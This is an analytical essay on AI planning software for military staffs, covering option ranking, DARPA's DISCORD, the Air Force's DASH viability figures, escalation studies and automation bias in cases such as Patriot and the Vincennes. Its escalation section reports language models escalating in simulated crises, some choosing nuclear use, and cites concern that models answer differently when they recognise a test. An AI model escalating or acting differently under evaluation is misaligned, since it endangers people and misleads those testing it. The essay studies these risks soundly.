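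Marine commanders set their criteria for comparing options before the wargame; those in Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria* include tempo, risk, logistics and likely friendly casualties. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk* has the staff write them even earlier, during mission analysis. Fixing the weights early too would make it harder for anyone to choose them to suit a favourite plan. But a commander may learn from the wargame that the helicopters matter more than she thought, and she should be free to change the weights. The software can allow for both if it records the original weights and shows the old ranking beside the new one.

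### Showing more than an order

If one option scores better than another on every measure, the staff can drop the weaker one without arguing about weights, because no set of positive weights would rank it first. Suppose the staff add a southern road that scores 0.75, 0.45 and 0.60. Option A beats it on all three measures, so the software can remove it and explain why. But the rule removes none of A, B and C, because none beats another on every measure, and it removes fewer options as the staff include more measures. It also depends on accurate scores, so a narrow loss on a noisy measure is a poor reason to delete a plan.

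Reporting ties is just as simple, but software that always prints a strict order can't do it. Under the first set of weights, B leads A by 0.026. The standard error of the gap between their on-time rates is 2.8 percentage points, and timeliness has a weight of 0.6, so random variation in the simulated draws alone gives that lead a 95 percent interval of about −0.007 to +0.059. Under the second set, C leads A by 0.004, give or take 0.038. Even if the robustness and asset scores were exact, an accurate display would show A as tied with the leader in both cases. It could include a note that the simulation doesn't separate the two and that the officer should decide on other grounds.

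An average can also hide very different failures. Most of the late runs on the direct road might have missed the deadline by twenty minutes, while a failed second lift could leave half the patients at the field hospital. An officer comparing 82 with 90 percent would not see this difference unless the screen also showed the range of arrival times and the worst few runs for each option, with what went wrong in them.

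A commander who can't settle on weights can ask how much she would lose by choosing the wrong option. Between timeliness weights of 0.6 and 0.8, B is never more than 0.011 behind the leading option, while A falls up to 0.026 behind and C up to 0.098. That is a reasonable argument for B, the northern road, even though it comes last under one of the two sets of weights. The argument depends on the range of weights considered, so the commander should choose that range herself.

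### DISCORD and the case for several plans

All these displays still treat the options as rivals, with one chosen and the rest discarded. Brender objects to discarding the rest. He describes staffs that habitually work out the plan their commander already wants and add "two throwaways". If all three plans are sound, he argues, the two not chosen become branch plans, ready for a change of circumstances, or deception plans, which an enemy will believe because they could have worked. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, makes a similar point by quoting current Army doctrine that a good plan helps people act effectively when unforeseen things happen. Harrell also writes that a division's planners may have about two days for the full process, and that completing it every day for several courses of action isn't realistic.

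DARPA wants software to supply the variety. In May 2026 it invited proposals for DISCORD (Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses). DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) describes a planned "tactics engine" that would combine live sensor data with detailed simulation and keep producing new tactics as the situation changes. The programme carries out Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation, which the Department of War (2026) announced in January as part of its AI strategy.

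The work has three technical areas. Sweetspot's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026), a contract listing with AI-generated summaries of DARPA's documents, outlines them:

- The Asymmetric Advantage Engine generates strategies quickly, using nonlinear time-series techniques. These analyse how a system changes over time when effects aren't proportional to causes.
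- Human-Machine Teaming aims to improve the way people and AI work together and to speed up their decisions.
- Live Adaptation Experimentation integrates the software and tests it on proving grounds that combine real forces, people in simulators and wholly simulated units.

The notice reproduced in IC News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation* lists some of the methods DARPA has in mind, including simplified physics models, game theory and recurrence quantification analysis, which measures how often a system returns to earlier conditions. DARPA also calls for "explainable outcomes" that commanders can validate.

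DISCORD will run for two consecutive 12-month phases. According to Sweetspot, DARPA will evaluate the competing teams and drop some during the programme, which will end with an exercise against enemy tactics new to the system. Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support (DISCORD Program)* (2026) adds that teams from IDA and MITRE, two non-profit research organisations, will take part in evaluation and demonstration. The detailed evaluation criteria are in a controlled addendum, so outsiders can't check how DARPA will decide whether two strategies are different enough to count separately.

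Proposals were originally due on 9 July 2026. DARPA later changed the timetable, and GovDash's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* gives 29 July. As of early October 2026, there was no public sign of an award and there were no results, so DISCORD is for now only an argument for a portfolio of plans over a single optimum.

One of DARPA's two reasons for preferring a portfolio is flexibility. With several good strategies available, commanders can use their own judgement and switch as conditions change. This flexibility is more useful if the plans fail for different reasons. A is late in 18 percent of runs and B in 22 percent. If their failures are unrelated, both are late in only about 16 runs out of 400. If the same storm closes both roads, that number could be as high as 72, and B would add nothing as a fallback for punctuality. Staff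 can count the overlap by running both options through the same simulated nights, which is a better test of diversity than how different the routes look on a map. A fallback also helps only if there is still time to switch, and ambulances halfway along the direct road may not have enough.

The second reason is that adversaries should be unable to "poison, stymie, or accurately predict" what a commander does. An enemy with similar software could work out the top-ranked plan and prepare for it. Suppose the enemy can ambush one road, and that guessing correctly cuts the convoy's on-time rate to 30 percent without affecting the other road. A headquarters that always takes the direct road because it is faster will then be on time 30 percent of the time. If it chooses at random, taking the direct road 48 percent of the time and the northern road 52 percent, its on-time rate is about 55 percent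 wherever the enemy waits:

0.48 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.78 ≈ 0.48 × 0.82 + 0.52 × 0.30 ≈ 0.55

Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Its drawback is that when the enemy isn't watching, the headquarters will often take the slightly slower road with no benefit. It also works only if the commander actually varies the choice. Ten excellent plans give no protection if the software ranks one of them first and officers nearly always take it.

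### How a list changes the choice

There are good reasons to expect officers to favour the option ranked first. *In Google We Trust* (2007), by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, describes an experiment in which students did search tasks while the researchers secretly swapped Google's first two results or reversed the first ten. The students still favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions further down were more relevant, probably because they had learned that Google's order was usually good. An officer who has found the system's top option sound twenty times will have learned to trust its ranking in the same way.

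A recommendation can also influence how people see the problem. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, had airline dispatchers and pilots reroute flights around bad weather. Some got a suggested route from the computer at the start, while others had to develop their own. When the suggestion was poor, the people who had seen it were more likely to choose it. This task is closer to headquarters work than web searching is, because professionals were making plans. But the study compared having a suggestion with having none, so it can't show how much labelling one option "best" affects choices when people already see the full list.

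The evidence that people choose more easily from fewer options is weaker than commonly believed. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), shoppers saw a display of either 24 jams or six. About 3 percent of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30 percent at the small one. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) later combined 50 experiments on too much choice and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. So there is no good basis for requiring that officers see exactly three options, or five. The better reason to keep the list short is that officers need time to check each plan.

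None of these experiments involved officers choosing between courses of action, but they do give a reason to leave the list unranked. Officers who have to compare A, B and C on their measures may notice that C uses nearly all the aircraft, while those given a list that starts with "1. Helicopters" may stop reading before they see this. In the Naval War College (2013) planning workbook, staff list each option's advantages and disadvantages before they compare merits, and software could present options in the same way.

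But even an unranked list has to show one option first. In alphabetical order, the direct road benefits from being called A. Random order spreads that advantage across the options, but it confuses two officers who are discussing "the second one" on different screens. An officer with four minutes and twelve unranked plans will also rank them herself, quite possibly by the first column of figures. That column is timeliness, so she would be giving timeliness a weight of 1 and ignoring the other criteria, which is a more extreme value judgement than either set of weights in the example.

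For a handful of options that differ in kind, as in the evacuation, an unranked table with the measures side by side seems better. With hundreds of options, the software has to filter and sort. It can still take the commander's weights first, group plans whose simulated results are too close to separate, and mark the weight at which the top-ranked plan changes. An officer who picks C will then at least know that it ranks first only when timeliness counts for nearly four-fifths of the score.

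## Testing whether the machine's options would work

A ranked list is only useful if most of the plans on it would work, and an officer can't judge how far to rely on it without knowing how often its plans would fail. A simple way to estimate this error rate is to have competent people mark each of the tool's options as viable or not, then calculate the share that aren't. But the result depends on who marks the options, what criteria they use, whether they know which plans came from a machine, and which problems the plans address.

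Experts disagree even about narrow questions. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, had four qualified military planners mark the same planning items pass or fail. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.42:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which the scorers agree, and Pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each planner passes half the items, two planners would agree on 50 percent of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.42 means they agree on 71 percent. A viability rate from a single scorer therefore depends partly on who that scorer is.

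Some of the disagreement comes from vague criteria. In the evacuation, one planner might reject option C because the crews can't refuel as fast as the plan assumes, while another might pass it as a good plan that needs a small correction. A written rule has to settle such cases before scoring starts. It also has to cover what the commander cares about. The planning framework in *IFPV* (2026) scores candidate plans from 1 to 5 on path smoothness, threat avoidance, resource consumption, coordination and whether units can engage their targets, but the commander's intent isn't one of those five criteria.

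Scorers who know that a plan came from a machine may judge it more leniently or look harder for faults. Organisers can hide the source with little effort by retyping all the plans in one format and shuffling them. They can then check whether this worked by asking the scorers to guess the source of each plan.

### DASH-1 and DASH-2

Most publicly available figures comparing software with human planners come from the US Air Force's DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, they first play a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. Software teams then spend two weeks writing new tools and trying them on similar scenarios, with feedback from the battle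 managers.

DASH-1, in April 2025, covered decisions about what to do with something on the battlefield, such as whether to target, rescue or resupply it. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that crews using the tools decided seven times faster on average. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with errors "on par with human error". If that means an equal error rate, the software also produced about three times as many wrong solutions. Practice may explain part of the gain in speed, because the crews played without the tools first. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half the crews start with the tools.

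In July 2025, six companies and a military software team took part in DASH-2, an experiment in choosing a weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The department called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance".

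Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that runs the series, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle; in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud.

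Claude's statement and the official one can both be true, because if people's plans often fail too, software can match their accuracy and still produce many plans that wouldn't work. "On par" means little to an officer who doesn't know how often people's plans fail, and the Air Force doesn't appear to have published that rate for DASH-2.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that about 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations were viable and valid, and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. By those figures, one fault caused more than two-thirds of the bad recommendations.

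When so many errors share a cause, 6,000 solutions amount to far fewer than 6,000 independent tests. In the extreme case, a tool's solutions to each problem are all right or all wrong, so a score of 70 percent on 20 problems is equivalent to 14 correct results out of 20. The 95 percent interval for that score is 48 to 85 percent, compared with 69 to 71 percent for 6,000 independent solutions. So a buyer should ask how many different problems a tool was tested on, and how different they were. For example, Vidra evaluated methods of generating courses of action on 50 scenarios, but they came from only five templates.

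The speed figures are also hard to reconcile. Ohlund said the software was 16 times faster, but the difference works out to 120 times per set of plans and 400 times per plan using Claude's figures. The organisers have not published a definition of what they timed, so outsiders cannot tell which comparison is fair.

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some outputs were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables. An officer about to use the plan needs these outputs counted as errors, even if a vendor could reasonably say the software wasn't at fault, because a headquarters will sometimes be missing data too.

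### DASH-3

DASH-3, in September 2025, tested software that builds a full course of action, including the timing of each part and supporting forces such as refuelling aircraft. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software could generate options in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid.

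This compares the best of seven tools with people's typical performance, so some of the best tool's lead may be luck. The Air Force hasn't given scores for the other six or said how many options the 97 percent covers. If the best tool produced 33 options and one failed, the 95 percent interval would run from about 85 to 99 percent, even if every option were an independent test.

Ohlund added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had put all the data into a uniform format and translated the narrative passages for its software. A headquarters would need somebody to do that work, and the figure of under a minute doesn't include the time it takes.

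The organisers also deliberately made the task hard for people. Participants had an hour to solve problems spanning land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, although most had trained mainly for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. But SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports a mix of junior and senior operators, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the data that battle managers normally use. The 48 percent is therefore a poor guide to how a staff would do on its usual problems with its usual data.

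Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The result therefore gives little assurance about mistakes like the infrared weapon in cloud.

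The standard for viability is also unclear. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not perfect. Such a plan could pass or fail depending on how strict the scorer was.

### The 2026 rounds and the missing method

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions from the earlier sprints in one experiment, called MASH. One team's software proposed actions, a second team's matched weapons or other capabilities to each action, and a third team's built the full course of action. Errors can build up across these stages. If each stage were right 90 percent of the time and the failures were unrelated, all three would be right for only 73 percent of plans.

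In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley, an Air Force public affairs official, describes the operators as "expert evaluators" and says the developers sat directly behind them. That seating arrangement is good for fixing faults quickly, but those operators could hardly score the plans blind. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a task, and with the tool could complete five or six in that time. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said data analysis was still under way and early trends matched the previous results.

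On 8 September, Henley (2026) reported on a later DASH round. Its organisers gave vendors and operators measurements of each trial as it ran, and Ohlund said the series was moving on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no viability rate. A single rate would be harder to interpret on such problems, because two competent scorers could reject each other's preferred plan.

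As of early October 2026 there was no public sign of a technical report, scoring sheet or data set for any of these experiments. The public accounts of DASH-3 don't identify the scorers or their written criteria, or reveal whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. Better evidence may exist inside the government, since the Department of War says that researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload during DASH-2. The experiments also had another purpose. Finney told DefenseScoop that they could prove "not that vendor A is better than vendor B", but that the process had improved. Evidence of a better process may be enough for writing requirements, but an officer deciding whether to rely on a particular tool needs that tool's error rate.

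MA-Bench is an example of a published method, although it tests mission analysis, the step before anyone develops options. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI company Scale AI, published ten fictional crises, 1,257 pass/fail requirements written by experts, and every graded answer. An AI judge applies the requirements. Before using the judge, they compared its verdicts with those of four planners. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.54 with the planners' majority verdict, compared with an average of 0.43 between planners.

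The best of 20 models got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58 percent for facts stated in a single document and 33 percent for judgements the model had to infer. About 60 percent of the failures on required items were omissions, which an officer can easily overlook because there is no wrong sentence to notice. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the mistakes the experts had listed in advance, but ranked fifth for covering what a brief should contain. A single viability rate would combine those two measures.

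Refusals also affect a model's score. A content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four of the five it wrote for another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored the unfinished briefs as they stood, which seems right, because an officer who gets half an answer doesn't have a plan. The benchmark has no briefs written by human staff, so a score of 62 percent doesn't show whether a model does better or worse than a headquarters would.

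### Reviewing 6,000 options

Faster generation leaves more work for whoever checks the options. Reviewing 6,000 options at ten seconds each would take 16.7 hours. If 70 percent are valid, 1,800 are invalid.

Ten seconds is also very little time to notice that a weapon's sensor won't work through cloud. At two minutes per plan, checking even ten machine-made plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write three plans themselves in DASH-2.

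| Valid options | Bad options in 6,000 | Still there if the reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 180 |
| 90% | 600 | 60 |
| 97% | 180 | 18 |

The table assumes that the reviewer is equally alert in every row. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the bottom row is probably too optimistic.

Rather than review 6,000 plans by hand, the staff can use software to check every plan against fixed rules, such as fuel limits or a ban on infrared weapons in cloud. They can then score a random sample to estimate the remaining error rate. Scoring 15 options from each of 20 problems, 300 in all, would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. If the errors were unrelated, that sample would estimate a 70 percent rate to within about five points. The estimate would be less precise if errors clustered by problem, as they seem to have done in DASH-2.

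The staff should also score the top few options for each problem separately, because those are the ones an officer will read. A tool with 70 percent valid options overall might rank the valid ones first. It might also rank invalid ones first if a mistaken assumption makes them look better than they are, as the refuelling time might for option C.

### Viable plans that lean one way

A tool could pass all these checks and still bias every decision in the same direction. Suppose the software always adds an armed escort when the evacuation route is under threat, and never suggests negotiating safe passage. Each plan might get the 60 patients to the port by 06:00. A scorer judging one plan at a time would have no reason to fail any of them, because the bias is only visible across many plans.

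Much of the public research on a tilt towards escalation puts language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. In Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight agents each ran a nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from a fixed list of actions. In each game, the same language model controlled all eight agents, and another model described the consequences of their actions. The researchers scored the actions by severity. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results, all five models tested escalated at the start to a statistically significant degree, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

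Games played only by machines can't show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. This is a problem for wargames that use a language model to play the enemy, because changing the enemy commander's character may not change how the model plays.

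Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes the models in Lamparth's study as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. In his own study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, and their 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

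In 21 games and 329 turns, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models without a deadline but only a third with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 percent. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. His totals imply that each win rate comes from four to eight games, so the rates are weak evidence about any one model. They are still a good reason to test planning software with and without a deadline, since most military orders contain one.

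No people played Payne's game, so it can't show that people would have backed down. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. His game also included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. These accidents may have made the crises more violent, but they don't explain why no model chose to withdraw. He has published his code and results, so others can rerun the games without the accidents.

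*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which compares how models choose targets in simulated conflicts, has a similar gap. The paper acknowledges that it has no baseline for acceptable behaviour. Without one, a study can show that one model is more aggressive than another but can't show that either is too aggressive. More restraint isn't always better, because a tool that always recommends waiting could leave the patients at the field hospital.

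Models also differ too much to support a general claim that language models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) compares seven models on 400 scenarios. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A headquarters that replaces the model in its planning software should therefore repeat the test. Test results may be misleading if a model recognises the test and answers differently, a concern raised by the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

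None of these studies shows that a tilt in running a nuclear power carries over to a task as different as drafting three ways of moving patients. But a headquarters can test its own software directly. The staff could write 20 problems in which a forceful option and a restrained one are equally good by the commander's criteria. Software with no tilt would rank the forceful option first in 16 or more of them only about 0.6 percent of the time. A panel of officers should rank the same options without seeing the software's answers, because the staff may have misjudged which options are equally good, and officers have tilts of their own.

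The staff can then change the wording of a problem without changing its substance. For the evacuation, one version of the order could call 06:00 the deadline, and another could call it the last chance to save the mission. The patients, roads and helicopters are the same in both, so if the helicopter option ranks higher in the second version, the wording has changed the recommendation.

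## When officers trust the advice too much or too little

Even after a headquarters has tested its planning software, it can lose the benefit if its officers rely on the advice too much or too little. An officer might over-rely on it by approving option C, the helicopters, without opening the airfield's report of a faulty fuel pump. She might under-rely on it if, because the software sent a convoy towards a fallen bridge last week, she rejects its sound plan for the northern road and spends ninety minutes drawing up a worse one by hand.

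Governments worry mostly about over-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. In experiments so far, though, cadets and serving personnel have shown more reluctance to rely on AI than deference to it.

### Accepting bad advice

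Officers check the software's advice least when they are busiest, and the software can add to their work. *The AI Danger In the Making*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, cites a National Academies study that drew on decades of research showing that people often understand automated systems poorly and find them laborious to deal with. In a headquarters, one sign of overload is that officers approve simple and complicated plans in the same few seconds.

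People also lower their guard when a system has performed well, even for a short time. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Tesla's then president tested Autopilot in 2016. He grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. They also cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable automated system tended to trust other systems as much. An officer used to a good commercial chatbot might likewise give the same trust to a planning tool that deserves less.

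When several people share responsibility for a plan, it can go unchecked. The planner assumes that the commander will check it, the commander assumes that the planner has, and both assume that whoever tested the software did. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a related motive, moral buffering, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* People who share a decision with a machine, or with the superiors who authorised it, can escape some of the guilt if it goes badly. Staff in this state tend to justify their choice by saying that the system ranked it first.

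Whole institutions can also trust a system too much. Kahn and colleagues recall in their CSET report that the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 managers of local branches because officials believed a faulty accounting system, even though this meant believing that hundreds of the managers were thieves.

When errors are rare, checking plans is also discouraging and gives an officer little practice in recognizing bad ones. The best tool in DASH-3 was reportedly right 97 percent of the time. If such a tool's errors are independent, an officer has a 54 percent chance of seeing none in her first 20 plans (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). At two minutes per plan, she would spend an average of 67 minutes reviewing plans for every bad one, compared with under seven minutes for a tool that is right 70 percent of the time.

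A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera supports this concern. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report it, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The finding doesn't give a miss rate for a tool at 97 percent, but a few invented catch rates show how much could be at stake:

| Tool | Bad plans in 100 | Share the officer catches | Bad plans she approves |
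|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | 30 | 90% | 3 |
| Right 97% of the time | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Right 97% of the time | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Right 97% of the time | 3 | 0% | 3 |

An officer who stopped checking the better tool's plans would approve no more bad plans than she did with the weaker tool, so the better tool is still worth having. But a headquarters that counts on its reviewers to catch nine errors in ten could let through up to ten times as many errors as it expects if they check less.

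The approval log can show when officers trust the AI too much. If its 97 percent rate of sound plans holds in use, 200 plans should include about six bad ones, and the chance of none is about 0.2 percent. A staff that has approved 200 in a row has therefore almost certainly approved at least one bad plan.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military case of over-reliance involves Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, one a British Tornado, killing three people.

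The crews were looking at radar tracks on a screen. In its automatic identification mode, Patriot labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF (identification friend or foe), an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in IFF. The labels were therefore wrong, and IFF, one of the main ways to catch the mistake, had failed too.

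In fully automatic mode, Patriot fires unless somebody stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and prioritises threats, but a person must order the engagement. According to Kahn and colleagues' CSET report, some of the 2003 incidents happened in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a track the software had misidentified. This is formally the same arrangement as an officer approving an option from a ranked list.

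Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system from the Army's guidance, their training and the system's reputation. The 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default and warned that crews facing a ballistic missile would have very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and did little to develop judgement. Patriot's reputation for success came from the 1991 Gulf War.

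In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found a series of human and machine failures. It concluded that the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission. The main mismatch was that Patriot operated among far more aircraft than missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties.

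When real threats are so rare, most warnings from even very accurate software are false. Suppose that all those sorties had flown past Patriot radars and the software had mistaken one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a threat. It would have raised 41 false alarms and warned correctly of the nine real attacks, so 82 percent of its warnings would have been wrong even though it labelled 99.9 percent of aircraft correctly. A crew that watched it identify friendly aircraft correctly all day could reasonably conclude that it was reliable, but its next warning would probably still be false.

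In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. He describes an earlier accident in which Patriot tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding applies the same explanation to the 2003 shootdowns. The Defense Science Board's criticism of the displays and software fits his explanation at least as well as it fits one based on crews' trust in the system.

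Patriot is therefore a less clear case of over-reliance than it is reputed to be. IFF was failing and the crews had very little time, so it isn't obvious that they could have recognised the labels as wrong. If they couldn't, the term over-reliance doesn't fit. More scepticism might have led them to hold fire, but they still wouldn't have known which tracks were friendly.

### Aegis and the Vincennes

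The Navy's Aegis system has much the same capabilities as Patriot, including firing without a human order. Kahn and colleagues compare the two in the CSET report to show that crews can have very different habits with similar technology. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and instructs sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

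Under the same manual, a crew that is short of time and has received no correct IFF response must assume that the contact is an enemy. So sailors can distrust their equipment and still be quick to fire. The comparison between the two services is also weak evidence, because there have been so few accidents and the services differ in their crews and missions as well as in their attitude to automation.

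One of those accidents involved the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship that shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. Later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They had strong reasons to expect an attack and read the data accordingly. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

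Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call this algorithm aversion, on the grounds that the crew rejected a correct output. The CSET report describes a crew that didn't seem to take the information in, which is a different failure. An officer who disbelieves a sound ranking needs evidence that the software is reliable, while one who misreads it needs a clearer display or a second reader. In the evacuation, an officer convinced that the enemy is watching the direct road might glance at "82%" and take it for the chance of an ambush, and telling her to trust the software more wouldn't correct that mistake.

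### Rejecting sound advice

Early mistakes do lasting damage to trust. Research that Horowitz and Kahn cite found that distrust grows once a system has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. With the 97 percent tool, about 14 officers in 100 will meet at least one bad plan among their first five, and some of them may give up on it. About 54 in 100 will see no error in their first 20 plans and may stop checking. Officers in the same headquarters can therefore come to trust the tool too much or too little purely because of which plans they happened to see first.

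Officers also have professional reasons to avoid relying on the software. Their standing depends on their judgement, and software that drafts plans competes with that judgement. Lushenko (2026) notes in *AI, trust, and the war room* that military organisations tend to be conservative about new technology, especially when it threatens existing cultures and missions. Officers who are confident in their own skill are also less inclined to use the software, sometimes with good reason. In a headquarters, this reluctance can look like diligence, as when planners work out their own option first and open the software only to check whether its option matches, or correct it so often that it saves no time.

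Advice that an officer can't check is easy to reject. If the screen gives the northern road a 78 percent chance of success but doesn't show what goes wrong in the other 22 percent, she has nothing to compare with what she knows about the road. She may still accept a familiar plan, but she will probably reject an unusual one, even though unusual plans are one reason for buying the software.

Fear of blame can push an officer to follow the software or to overrule it. If patients arrive late after she follows its plan, investigators will ask why she didn't check it. If she had overruled the plan, they would ask why she ignored a system that the Army had bought and tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. Inaction is therefore safer for her career, so she will be tempted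 to withhold approval from a plan that needs it, and to let a plan run if it goes ahead unless she objects.

### The aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn tested some of these influences on roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, several of its allies, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

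In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds for officers, an officer who has just taken a short course on AI may defer to AI advice more than a colleague with no training would.

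The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it includes every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. For people who do little better than guessing, taking advice from a well-tested system is often sensible. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

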